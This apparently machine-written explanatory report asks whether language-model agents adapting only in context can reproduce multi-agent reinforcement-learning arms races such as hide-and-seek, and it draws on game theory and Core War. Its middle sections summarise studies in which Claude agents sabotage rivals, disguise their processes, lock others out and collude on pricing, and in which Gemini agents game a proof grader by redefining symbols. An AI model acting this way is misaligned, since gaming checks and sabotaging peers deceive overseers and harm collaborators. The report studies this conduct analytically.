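# Can language-model agents that adapt only in context reproduce the arms races of multi-agent reinforcement learning?

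## Hide-and-seek's six phases, and what it means to adapt without changing weights

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm makes actions that earned more reward more likely. In modern work the agent is nearly always a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights, and the algorithm trains it by making many small changes to those numbers (weight updates). Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several such agents in one environment, so the problem each agent faces changes as the others learn.

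In 2019, researchers at OpenAI had two teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek hundreds of millions of times. The teams developed six successive strategies, most of which involved tools that the agents were never rewarded for touching. Language models can also play against one another and change their play in response, but they usually do so with fixed weights and over tens of rounds. Whether this kind of adaptation can produce a similar succession of strategies depends on what happened in hide-and-seek and on what a model with fixed weights can still change.

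### Tasks that agents set one another

In machine learning, a curriculum is a sequence of tasks that a researcher arranges so that a learner can master something it could not have learned directly. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) gives the name autocurriculum to a sequence that learners produce themselves by adapting to each other. Its example is a person alone at a Go board who tries to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns the task into a game that has occupied people for millennia.

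The mechanism is easiest to see in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. If player two changes strategy, player one's best response, the strategy that earns most against player two's new one, may also change, giving player one something new to learn. Once player one has learned it, player two may have something new to learn in turn. Leibo and colleagues call a long run of such new challenges an arms race, a term from evolutionary biology.

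Leibo and colleagues also warn that the challenges agents pose to each other are not guaranteed to be new. In rock-paper-scissors, players can keep countering each other forever while the same three challenges recur. Forgetting can have the same effect in a richer game, because an old strategy can return and win if the current agents have lost the ability to beat it. For this reason, they note, successful training schemes generally make agents play against a large and varied set of their predecessors as well as the latest version.

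### The game

The hide-and-seek experiment comes from *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). One to three hiders and one to three seekers move around a simulated arena with three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. At each time step, every hider earns +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers earn the opposite. Each game, or episode, lasts 240 time steps. During the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers cannot move and nobody earns anything, which gives the hiders time to run away or move the boxes and ramps. An agent that strays too far outside an 18-metre square loses 10 points.

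An agent can move or turn, grab the nearest object in front of it, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. No part of the reward depends on boxes or ramps.

Baker and colleagues trained the agents by self-play: a single network played every hider and every seeker, each acting on its own observations. (When they gave each agent its own weights, all six phases still appeared, but took more episodes.) The training algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO. Write $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$. After a batch of play, PPO estimates an advantage $\hat A$ for each action, which is how much better the action turned out than the network's average action in that situation. It then changes the weights so as to increase

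$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(l\,\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(l,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\right)\right], \qquad l = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}.$$

The ratio $l$ measures how much more or less likely the action has become since the batch was collected. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, as here, raising a good action's probability by more than a fifth does not increase the objective any further. This clipping keeps training stable and makes behaviour change in small steps. The procedure gives an agent no way to change its play in the next game because it lost once to a new trick.

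The opponents also always ran on the current weights. Baker and colleagues describe no opponent archive (a store of earlier strategies to test new ones against), so the succession of phases they found did not depend on this safeguard, which Leibo and colleagues recommend.

### Six phases

At first the hiders run and the seekers chase, both crudely. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders start to build forts. They use the preparation phase to drag boxes together or against a wall and lock them, which keeps the seekers out. After another 75 million episodes, the seekers learn to drag a ramp to the fort, climb it and drop inside. The hiders need only 10 million more to learn to haul the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building.

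Baker and colleagues believed this would be the last phase, because the ramps had seemed to be the seekers' only tool and the seekers could now neither move nor unlock them. But after 380 million training episodes in total (almost 390 million, according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*), the seekers began what the researchers called box surfing.

A locked ramp can't be moved, but an agent can still walk up it. The boxes are too high to climb from the floor, so the seeker moves an unlocked box next to the locked ramp, walks up the ramp and steps onto the box. It then grabs the box it is standing on and moves. The simulator applies the movement force to the agent's body whether or not the agent is touching the ground, and the grab ties the agent to the box, so the box slides across the floor with the seeker on top. When they reach the fort, the seeker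 jumps in. This works because the simulated agent can move without pushing against anything. A person standing on a real crate can only push against the crate, which pushes back, so the two would stay roughly where they were.

The designers wrote that movement rule without foreseeing what it permitted, though they had predicted that agents would build forts. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies, and Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team had been "definitely surprised".

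In the sixth phase, which Quanta Magazine dates to 458 million episodes, the hiders respond by locking every box and ramp before building. This only partly works. The hiders' reward kept falling after they discovered the strategy, and Baker and colleagues think this is likely because a team of one or two often runs out of time to lock everything. During preparation, teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider did, and teams of three locked 36% more.

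The gaps between phases are very uneven: 25, 75, 10, about 270 and about 78 million episodes. Ramp defence presumably came fast because the hiders already knew how to drag and lock objects. Surfing needed a sequence of actions (fetch the box, place it, climb, step across, grab, ride), and the early actions earn no reward by themselves.

The forts and ramp use seem to depend on competition with another team. Baker and colleagues tested something close to this by training agents in the same arena with a reward for novelty instead of for hiding or seeking. Agents rewarded only for novel box positions moved the boxes a great deal. When the reward covered everything an agent could observe, they moved the boxes far less, and a more elaborate novelty reward designed for such cases did only slightly better. The remaining movement looked undirected.

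### What the succession needed

The default network had 1.6 million weights, which is small by present standards. It took 132.3 million episodes, or 31.7 billion frames (one frame per time step), to reach ramp defence, in 34 hours of training. The phase timings add up to 110 million episodes. Baker and colleagues don't explain the difference, and both figures are best read as orders of magnitude.

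Batch size, the amount of experience used in each weight update, was one of several things that could stop the succession early. The default was 64,000 chunks of ten time steps each. Halving it barely changed the number of episodes needed, but the paper reports that runs at 16,000 and 8,000 "never converged". OpenAI's own account is more careful, saying that those runs did not reach ramp defence within their allotted episodes, so they might have reached it with more.

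The critic's input also mattered. The critic is a second network, used only during training, that estimates future reward and so helps PPO judge which actions were good. In the main experiment, its input covered the whole arena, including everything hidden from the agents. When Baker and colleagues restricted that input to what the agents could observe, the teams never got past ramp use with the same computing budget.

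Agents also got further when the arena varied more, which is slightly odd because randomising makes the task harder in the obvious sense. With random walls and random starting positions, all six phases appeared, even with one agent on each side and seven boxes of fixed shape. Without the walls, teams of one to three got through four phases and single agents through two, in which the hiders ran away and used boxes as movable shields. Agents in a completely fixed arena also got through two.

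Baker and colleagues write that the space of strategies in hide-and-seek is "inherently bounded" and will probably not go beyond the six phases. Another system could therefore, in principle, match this arms race without producing an endless one.

Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist then at the University of Stuttgart, asked in Quanta Magazine whether such work aims to imitate evolution, which fits a creature to one niche, or the ability of people and higher animals to handle new situations on the spot. The distinction bears directly on language models. The hide-and-seek agents clearly adapted in the evolutionary way. They had short-term memory within a game, but they acquired new strategies only through changes to their weights, and learning to counter surfing took tens of millions of games.

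### Learning from the input alone

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage. After training, developers normally fix the model's weights, the numbers it learned, so every user runs the same ones. The input, called the context, still varies, and includes the instructions, any documents and the conversation so far. Suppose the context contains the lines "blick = 2", "dax = 4" and "blick dax = 6", followed by a request for the value of "dax dax". A capable model will answer 8. It has learned a small code from three examples, but it won't retain that code in the next conversation.

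*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) describes in-context learning as the ability to pick up new patterns from examples in the prompt without any weight update, even patterns absent from training. A model whose weights stay the same throughout an experiment is called a frozen model.

Calling a model "frozen" can mislead, because a context still alters its computation much as a weight update would. Dherin and colleagues show that, in a transformer (the architecture of nearly all current language models), a block that reads a context computes the same thing as a block without that context whose weights have undergone a small, mathematically simple change. The alteration lasts only as long as the context is there, and the equivalence leaves open whether a context can teach everything that training can. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that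 it can, since it treats in-context learning as a kind of inference over concepts the model already acquired in training, with the context narrowing down which of them applies. If in-context learning is only that, a frozen model can select strategies and perhaps combine them, but it may struggle to find one as unfamiliar as surfing.

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, write the behaviour of a language-model agent as $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)$, with weights $\theta$ and context $c$. Experience can affect later behaviour by changing either one. Adapting through context is quick, since what happened in one task is available in the next. But the context has limited room for old and new experiences, and the model must process all of it again each time. Weights store experience without using that room, but updating them takes a lot of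 computation, and an update that helps with one task can worsen performance on others.

They compared the two routes on 109 tasks, including repairing software, fixing database queries and taking measurements in a simulated laboratory, using a model with nine billion weights. The frozen model without memory succeeded 28.8% of the time. Adding records of its earlier attempts to the context raised this to 49.4%, and reinforcement learning on top of that raised it only to 51.6%. With the records in context, however, the agent often skipped inspecting the task and checking its work, habits that the added weight updates partly restored. Skipping inspection would hurt an agent whose opponent had just changed tactics. None of these tasks involved an opponent, though, and Mirtaheri and colleagues cite an earlier comparison, on an adversarial instruction-following task, in which weight updates did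 better.

### Where a frozen model can keep what it has learned

A round here means one cycle in which agents play, see the result and may revise their strategy; it can contain many games. A frozen model retains nothing from one round to the next by itself, so something outside the weights has to carry the information. The three main candidates are the transcript of earlier play, a written memory, and program code that has survived a selection loop.

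A toy version of hide-and-seek shows the difference. A house has a cellar, an attic and a shed. In each game, the hider picks one room and the seeker searches one. A round is five games. In round one, the seeker searches the cellar four times and the shed once, and the hider loses most of the games because it usually hides in the cellar.

With a transcript, the context for round two contains the record of all five games. The model infers the seeker's preference from it and hides in the attic. If the seeker later starts searching the attic, those games are added to the record, which then contains both the old habit and the switch. When the context is full, the oldest games drop out.

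With written memory, the model writes itself a note after round one: "The seeker prefers the cellar. Use the attic." In round two it reads the note and hides in the attic, so its behaviour is the same as before. The difference appears when the seeker changes, because the note is then wrong and the model no longer has the earlier games to re-examine.

With code and a selection loop, the model writes twenty short programs, each of which takes the list of the seeker's past searches and returns a room to hide in. The selection loop, a program outside the model, plays each candidate a hundred times against the seeker's current program and keeps the best scorer, which might be "hide where the seeker has looked least often in the last ten games". That program does the hiding in round two. The model doesn't need to remember anything, because the improvement is saved in a file. The loop discards the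 other nineteen programs because they scored lower, even if the ideas behind them sounded sensible. Digital Red Queen, an experiment with programs that fight inside a simulated computer, works in a similar way.

Existing systems mix these forms. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) tests how language-model agents adapt to each other in shared games. Each agent plays five trials on one map under a hidden rule. Between trials it keeps an objective record of what its actions did, summaries of earlier trials and its own free-form notes, but not the full conversation. Voyager, an earlier agent mentioned in *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), stores skills as executable code.

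Li and colleagues also directly compared transcripts with notes. They designed twenty text games with hidden and often perverse rules (in one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion, while hard work does not) and had frozen models play each game for five or ten episodes. The model Kimi K3 averaged a normalised score of 31.9 when it kept nothing between episodes, 40.4 when it wrote itself lessons, and 48.0 when it reread the complete transcripts. Li and colleagues argue that lessons did worse than transcripts because a summary can turn a half-understood result into a rule. In one run of a game about combining ingredients into gems, a model responded to a failed combination by writing an instruction to avoid many others, including one that would have worked.

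The advantage of transcripts did not carry over to Claude Opus 5, which averaged 36.6 with no memory, 48.8 with lessons and 48.2 with transcripts. The best memory method for that model was EvoTest, which rewrites both a guiding prompt and a small program for reading the state of the game, and averaged 51.3. The ranking of ways to store what an agent learns therefore varies by model. Still, the scores show that frozen models can learn unfamiliar rules within a handful of episodes. But the rules of these games don't change. Li and colleagues also found agents repeating a strategy that partly worked instead of trying alternatives, a habit that a changing opponent would exploit.

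### Four tests for a comparable arms race

For the comparison with hide-and-seek to hold, a group of frozen models would have to pass the four tests below. The tests are this report's own, based on the ways Leibo and colleagues say an autocurriculum can fail and on what the hide-and-seek agents achieved.

1. Each side answers the other's change. A new strategy counts as an answer if it does better against the opponent's new play than the old strategy did, and if the opponent's change is what brought it about. Agents whose play merely wanders fail this test, and so do agents who are simply getting better at the game. In hide-and-seek the order of events speaks for real answers, since locking away ramps is pointless until somebody climbs them. Still, Baker and colleagues report no control run in which one team stopped learning while the other continued.

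2. The answers are new. The strategy should be absent from the agents' instructions and from what they could already do. A network that starts from random weights passes almost automatically. A language model has read a great deal about games and tactics, quite possibly including accounts of box surfing, and for such a model this may be the hardest of the four. The surprise of the designers is imperfect evidence, but hide-and-seek has more than one case of it. In a variant where hiders had to protect food, Baker and colleagues expected a large fort around the food. The hiders instead pushed the immobile seekers into a corner during preparation and walled them in.

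3. Gains are kept. Later strategies should still cope with earlier opponents. Agents may drop an old move, as the chess program AlphaZero dropped openings it had once favoured, provided that they don't start losing to old strategies again. The hiders of the sixth phase still lock the ramps, which is a good sign, although Baker and colleagues report no matches between late hiders and early seekers. Nor do weight updates protect everything. On a separate test of keeping count of boxes that had moved out of sight, the agents of the first phase did extremely well, and those of later phases had lost the ability.

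4. The succession runs through several steps. One counter-move is not yet a race. Hide-and-seek went through five changes of strategy after the opening chase, and its most impoverished versions through one.

The tests are deliberately separate because passing one doesn't guarantee passing another. Players of rock-paper-scissors can pass the first indefinitely without making progress, and an agent can invent something new without being prompted by an opponent. Checking whether gains persist requires matches between strategies from different rounds, because a team's reward may hardly change over time when both sides improve together.

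### Episodes and rounds

Box surfing took 380 million episodes, while experiments with language-model agents run for tens of rounds. At fifty rounds, the ratio is 7.6 million to one. But an episode and a round measure different things, so it doesn't follow that language models learn millions of times faster or that fifty rounds are too few.

An episode is one game, and a round can hold many. In the toy house above, a selection loop that plays each of twenty programs a hundred times runs 2,000 games per round and 100,000 in fifty rounds, which lowers the ratio to 3,800 to one. Researchers also define "round" in different ways. In the experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues, a round consists of sixteen parallel attempts at one task.

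A reinforcement-learning agent also does not reconsider its strategy after each episode. In hide-and-seek, one small adjustment of the weights used a default batch of 640,000 time steps, about as many as a single agent experiences in 2,700 episodes. A language model may reread the entire history and replace its whole plan in a single round.

The two kinds of agent also learn different things. Leibo and colleagues distinguish choosing a strategy from implementing it through a sequence of elementary actions. The hide-and-seek agents had to learn both, starting from pushes and turns. A language model playing a text game can often just name its move, such as "Lock all the boxes", whereas the hiders had to learn to find each box, reach it and lock it before time ran out. An unknown but probably large share of the 380 million episodes went into learning to implement strategies.

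Even within reinforcement learning, the number of episodes needed depends on the method. In *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) used a simpler, four-phase version of hide-and-seek and reached all four phases with half the experience that ordinary self-play needed. Their method starts many games from situations the agents have already visited and are currently learning the most from. To explain why this helps, they use the example of a chain of rock-paper-scissors games in which the first player earns a reward only by winning all $n$ in a row. Random play from the beginning needs on the order of $3^n$ attempts to see a single reward. Starting from the last game and working backwards reduces the total to a number proportional to $n$. Much of the experience is thus used up in finding a rare success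 by chance, and a learner with a better idea of where to look needs less of it.

Language models get their idea of where to look from pretraining, the long initial training on text. A full account of their experience would have to include the enormous number of weight updates in pretraining, which the count of fifty rounds leaves out. Pages read can't be converted into games of hide-and-seek played, so it is safer to compare the number of strategic changes that the other side answered than the amount of experience.

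## The view that reading the history is enough

The most optimistic answer is that a frozen model needs only a record of what the other agents did. Pretraining has given it a large stock of strategies and some idea of what each is good against. It can use the record to identify which strategy an opponent is using and work out a reply before the next round. That reply enters the opponent's record and gives the opponent something new to answer, so two models that only read and reply could create an autocurriculum for each other. On this view, most of the 380 million episodes that led to box surfing were needed because the agents started from random weights, and a pretrained model doesn't have to repeat them.

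Adapting in context also suits parties who meet repeatedly. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), which concerns repeated negotiation, describes weight updates as poorly suited to adaptation during use. It also warns that a static strategy can be too cautious and fall arbitrarily far short of the best result. These are reasons to want adaptation in context, but they don't show that it works. The most general argument that it does is a mathematical proof.

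### Inferring the opponent and replying

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, shows that agents who infer their opponents' strategies from play and respond sensibly will eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The proof covers one fixed game that the same agents play for infinitely many rounds. In each round, they choose their actions simultaneously and then see everyone's choices. The agents know their own payoffs and give later rounds somewhat less weight than earlier ones.

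A strategy here is a rule that takes the whole history of play and returns an action, or a probability for each action. By this definition, a frozen model keeps the same strategy even if its moves change constantly, because the same history always produces the same probabilities. This answers the objection that an opponent who is also learning keeps changing strategy. The agent's task is to work out which rule the opponent has been following from the start.

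Kang assumes that each agent begins with a probability for every rule its opponent might follow and revises these by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. The basis for applying this assumption to language models is research that finds in-context learning resembles Bayesian inference, at least in repeated settings that do not change. The agent must also start with a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives some probability to what the opponent actually does. In the version of the proof meant for language models, the agent considers a finite set of candidate rules, which must include the true one. Continued play must also eventually expose every wrong candidate that would call for a different reply than the true rule does.

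The reply is harder to justify than the inference. Language models choose their words partly at random, and Kang cites experiments in which the probabilities a model states don't fit the choices it makes. So the proof does not require the agent to weigh all its beliefs and compute the best reply to them. Instead, the agent draws one candidate from the menu, with the probability it currently gives that candidate, and plays the best reply to it. Kang calls this posterior-sampling best response. If the agent gives candidate $g$ the probability $p(g)$, and payoffs run from 0 to 1, then by its own beliefs it loses at most

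$$D = 1 - \sum_g p(g)^2$$

compared with the best reply to all the candidates together.

$D$ is the probability that two independent draws from the agent's beliefs give different candidates. As far as the agent can tell, the opponent's true rule is one such draw, and the guess it replies to is another. The agent's reply is the best possible when the two match and loses at most 1 otherwise, so its expected loss is at most $D$. This limit is 0.5 for an agent split evenly between two candidates, 0.18 at 90 to 10, and about 0.02 at 99 to 1. As evidence accumulates, an agent that acts on a single guess therefore plays almost as well as one that weighs all the candidates. Once every agent predicts the others well and replies almost optimally, play is close to an equilibrium.

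### Six rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

One of Kang's test games is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3, and if both defect, each earns 0. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator loses 5.

Suppose an agent considers three rules equally likely. Its opponent might always cooperate, always defect, or retaliate, which here means that it cooperates until the agent defects against it, then defects for three rounds and returns to cooperation. (This is a simplified form of a rule that Kang uses.) The opponent is in fact a retaliator. A possible course of play is:

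| Round | Belief: cooperator / retaliator / defector | Rule drawn | Agent | Opponent | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | retaliator | cooperates | cooperates | 3 |
| 2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | cooperator | defects | cooperates | 5 |
| 3 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | either | defects | defects | 0 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 0 | retaliator | defects | defects | 0 |
| 5 | 0, 1, 0 | retaliator | defects | defects | 0 |
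| 6 | 0, 1, 0 | retaliator | cooperates | cooperates | 3 |

The opponent cooperates in round one, which eliminates the rule of always defecting. In round two the agent happens to draw the unconditional cooperator, so it defects, which is the best reply to that rule. The opponent's move in that round doesn't help the agent distinguish the two remaining rules, because it would be the same under both. In round three defecting is the best reply to either rule, because it exploits a cooperator again or avoids losing 5 to a retaliator. The opponent then defects, which an unconditional cooperator never does, so the agent knows it faces a retaliator. It waits out the punishment and cooperates from round six onwards.

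Cooperation is the right reply to a retaliator because cooperating earns 12 over four rounds, while defecting earns 5 and then three zeros. Even if the agent values each round at only three quarters of the one before, cooperating earns 8.2 against 5. The agent guessed wrong and earned 11 in six rounds, where steady cooperation would have earned 18. But if it had always cooperated, it would never have learned which kind of opponent it faced, because the two kinds behave identically until one of the players defects.

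A short-sighted agent does much worse with equally good predictions. It predicts only the opponent's next move and picks the action that earns the most in that round. In the prisoner's dilemma this is always to defect, which earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperating opponent and 0 instead of −5 against a defecting one. Against the retaliator it would repeatedly earn 5, 0, 0, 0, an average of 1.25 per round. Two such agents would defect forever and earn nothing. Kang proves that agents of this kind reach an equilibrium, but only that of a single round, because they don't consider the later rounds in which cooperation is rewarded.

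### What the proof leaves out

Kang also tested this with Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small open model. Two copies played each other in five games, with 20 runs per game and at least 200 rounds per run. In one condition the model answered directly, with its reasoning switched off. In another it predicted the opponent's next move before choosing, and in a third it used posterior sampling. By rounds 190 to 200, play matched some equilibrium in every case except one, a buyer-and-seller game in which the model scored 0% when answering directly. When the score counted only one particular cooperative pattern, posterior sampling followed it 99.5% to 100% of the time, and the other two conditions never did. When the agents also had to learn their payoffs from noisy rewards, posterior sampling followed the pattern 73% to 79% of the time, and the other conditions did so at most 15% of the time.

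These numbers are weaker evidence about reading a history than they seem. The prompt described the cooperative pattern and told each agent to expect it from its opponent, so Kang treats the result as evidence that agents can carry out a target behaviour once they have favourable beliefs. In the posterior-sampling condition, the model only guessed the opponent's rule, and a program outside the model then played candidate replies against that guess and picked the one that earned the most.

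The proof also excludes a class of games that matters here. A player can reply well to whatever mixture of actions the others use, or commit openly to one action while the others reply in their own interest. Kang leaves out games in which the open commitment earns every player less than replying well always secures, and names rock-paper-scissors as an example. The toy house with a cellar, an attic and a shed is another. If each side earns 1 for success, a hider who replies well can escape at least two times in three, but one who announces a room never escapes. A seeker who replies well can find the hider at least one time in three, but one who announces a room never does. At least in its simplest form, then, hide-and-seek lies outside the theorem, because both sides do worse when they are predictable.

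The theorem also requires a grain of truth, meaning that the agent must give some probability to the strategy its opponent actually uses. An agent whose menu of strategies doesn't include box surfing gets no guarantee against a seeker who surfs, and arms races consist of such moves. The theorem doesn't strictly need a short menu, since a model could in principle give some tiny probability to every possible strategy, but Kang's method for language models and the simulations both use one.

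Convergence to equilibrium also ends a race, since nobody at an equilibrium has a reason to change. This alone doesn't count against the view, because hide-and-seek probably ends too. Baker and colleagues observed six phases and thought further ones unlikely. But the theorem establishes only where play ends up, not how long it takes to get there or whether strategies change once or a hundred times on the way.

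Under Kang's assumptions, the agent passes the test of answering the opponent, because its replies improve as its model of the opponent improves. It fails the test of novelty, at least when it chooses from a given set of strategies. The theorem doesn't establish whether later strategies still work against earlier opponents, or whether there is a succession of strategies at all.

### Three agents and one backend

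Kang's agents choose from two or three actions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a much more open contest, modelled on behaviour that the company had seen in real use. In each run, three instances of one Claude model had to rewrite the same backend (the part of an application that runs on a server), each in a different programming language. At the start, the instances had no information about each other. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic carried out 120 runs per model.

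Every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents sabotaged their rivals' work while protecting their own, and their methods became more aggressive as the run went on. They stopped one another's programs and disguised the origin of their own. In many runs one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out, and in some every agent but one gave up. In other runs the agents worked out that their rivals merely had conflicting instructions. They apologised in writing, removed their sabotage and asked for a human to decide.

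How a run ended depended heavily on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, with dozens unresolved when time ran out. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, the agents agreed on a truce only after one had won by force and they had undone that outcome. Anthropic suspects that part of the difference lies in how consistently a model considers what others are trying to do and how they will react. It attributes the worst spirals to the two older models' repeated failure to do this.

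Of the three studies, this one provides the best evidence for the view that reading is enough. No weights changed in those four hours, so whatever the agents learned about one another they learned from context. Two of the published reasoning excerpts explain a disguise as a way past a rival's countermeasure, which looks like a real answer to an opponent's move, so the escalation probably passes the first test. But Anthropic reports no comparison run with a rival who doesn't respond, and an agent that tries harsher methods whenever something blocks it would also escalate. Anthropic also found elsewhere in the same work that copies of one model tend to make the same choices, so three copies might escalate together without reacting closely to each other.

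The sabotage does not look new. Blocking access, stopping programs and disguising them are familiar techniques in computer security, and a model trained on large amounts of text about computers could use them from memory. A better candidate for new behaviour is the tournament that agents proposed and held in several Mythos 5 runs to compare the performance of their versions. The agent working in the language Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the others conceded and gave up their own instructions. Nobody had told the agents to do this. But the Rust agent called the contest a "bake-off", an established term for such a comparison, so this too may have been a known idea applied in a new setting.

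The runs provide no evidence on whether agents keep their gains. Each run began with new instances, and Anthropic describes neither a memory that passed from one run to the next nor any matches that pitted early tactics against late ones. The runs partly pass the test of several steps, since many went through more than one round of measure and countermeasure. But the coding agents had something to agree on and made truces, so their runs are limited evidence about hide-and-seek, where neither team can gain from a truce because one team's gain is exactly the other's loss. The agents in Anthropic's pricing game also had something to agree on, and they colluded instead of competing.

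### A cheat and its opponents

Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* on 3 September 2026. The title and date come from The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*, and the details below also come from press accounts. According to Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, the study's six researchers wanted to see how a large group of agents collaborates and did not plan to study cheating.

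They gave 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The agents had a public message board, private messages and a shared library, into which the system copied every proof that the automatic grader accepted. Once the grader accepted a proof, that problem closed to the other agents. The instructions forbade cheating and said that any attempt would be rejected with zero credit, but only the grader enforced this.

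After 57 minutes the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. Then one of them, prover-theta, got stuck on a flaw in how the grader read its answer, worked around it, and noticed a larger gap. An agent could redefine the symbols in a conjecture so that the claim became trivial while its text stayed the same, and the grader would accept the proof. Other agents found the trick in the shared library, and some wrote it down in their own reference files. Within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

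Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports how the paper's agents divided. Nine per cent exploited the flaw outright, 5% hesitated and then joined in, and 24% became whistleblowers, who refused to cheat and acted against those who did. The remaining 62% never noticed. With 100 agents, that makes 14 cheats and 24 whistleblowers. These are totals for the whole run, so they don't show how quickly either group grew.

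The five late converts are the clearest case of adaptation by reading. Some saw fraudulent proofs enter the library and inferred that the warning in their instructions was a bluff. Others kept losing problems to cheats while they worked on honest proofs. In *Can AI agents police each other?*, Kumari (2026) describes the study as finding that they began to treat the automatic checks as the real rules. They changed strategy in response to what their competitors did, and cheating served them better than honest work, which could no longer win a problem. This passes the first test, although they copied their opponents' strategy rather than countering it.

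The whistleblowers pass only half of this test, because they clearly responded to the cheating but did not change the result. Prover-beta, for example, lost a difficult problem, found the trick in the library, warned others, filed bug reports and stopped work in protest. Others proposed better checks for the grader. None of this had any effect on the result because the agents could neither remove a false proof nor reopen a problem, and nobody was monitoring their complaints. The cheats therefore never had to respond to the whistleblowers, and the sequence stopped after one exploit, its imitation and a protest.

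Like box surfing, the exploit turned an oversight by the designers into a winning move. That is some evidence of novelty, with two reservations. Prover-theta found the trick while struggling with the grader, before any competitor had used it, so opponents had little to do with the discovery. The trick also relied on an ordinary feature of Lean that the model may well have met in training. Whether the agents would keep their gains was not tested, because the contest ended once every problem had closed and there was no later opponent to try the strategies on. The accounts also describe a single run, so it is hard to tell how often such an opposition would form.

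The 62 agents who noticed nothing also cast doubt on the view. They had access to the same library, but the problems ran out before they learned of the trick. A far larger group of agents apparently failed to react even with plenty of time. Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* reports on Moltbook, a social network that some 200,000 verified agents have joined. Ming Li, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland who studied it, found that votes and comments from others had no effect on the agents and that they didn't change over time. Moltbook is a poor test of competition, because people were steering many of the agents and an agent lost nothing by ignoring the rest. But every agent could read what the others wrote, and by Li's account this was not enough to change its behavior.

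## The view that a frozen model also needs a selection loop

A second view is that frozen models could sustain an arms race if a selection loop, like the one in the toy house, tested the strategies they propose and kept the best for them to build on. The models wouldn't need to notice what their opponents are doing.

This view starts from the idea that a model may be good at writing plausible strategies but bad at telling which of them will work. Testing makes up for that weakness only if the test gets harder as the strategies improve. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) describes a fixed test as a ceiling for self-improving agents and lets the evaluator evolve along with the agent instead. In a competitive game, opponents can serve as the evolving evaluator. If every winner joins the pool of opponents, each success makes the next one harder, and nobody has to write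 new tests.

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) tried this with GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, in the programming game Core War. Their method is named after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay in the same place. Biologists use the Red Queen's name to describe species that must keep evolving just to hold their own against evolving competitors.

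### A game between programs

Core War is a 1984 game in which players write short programs, called warriors, in a simple assembly language called Redcode. A simulator puts the warriors at random positions in a shared circular memory, which in this experiment has 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction. It then executes one instruction from each warrior in turn. A warrior starts with one process, a pointer to the next instruction to execute. A process ends when it reaches a DAT instruction, and a warrior loses when it has no processes left.

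The memory makes no distinction between code and data, so a warrior can overwrite its opponent's instructions or its own. One of the simplest warriors, the imp, moves through memory by copying its only instruction into the next cell and executing the copy. Bombers scatter DAT instructions for opponents to execute, replicators copy themselves elsewhere, and scanners search for the enemy before attacking. A warrior can also start up to 8,000 extra processes, and an opponent then has to kill every one. People developed these tactics in their own arms race by testing new programs against each other, according to a plain-language account of Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen* experiment.

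For a battle between $N$ warriors over $\mathcal{T}$ time steps (at most 80,000 here), the score of warrior $i$ is

$$F_i = \sum_{\tau=1}^{\mathcal{T}} \frac{N}{\mathcal{T}} \cdot \frac{A^i_\tau}{\sum_j A^j_\tau},$$

where $A^i_\tau$ is 1 if the warrior is alive at step $\tau$ and 0 if it is dead. In other words, the simulator hands out $N$ points evenly over the battle, and the warriors still alive at each step share that step's portion. If two warriors fight and one dies halfway through, both earn 0.5 in the first half and the survivor earns another 1 in the second, so the result is 1.5 to 0.5. Had the survivor won after a tenth of the time, it would have earned 1.9. The score therefore rewards staying alive and also killing early. Each reported score is an average over 20 battles with different starting positions.

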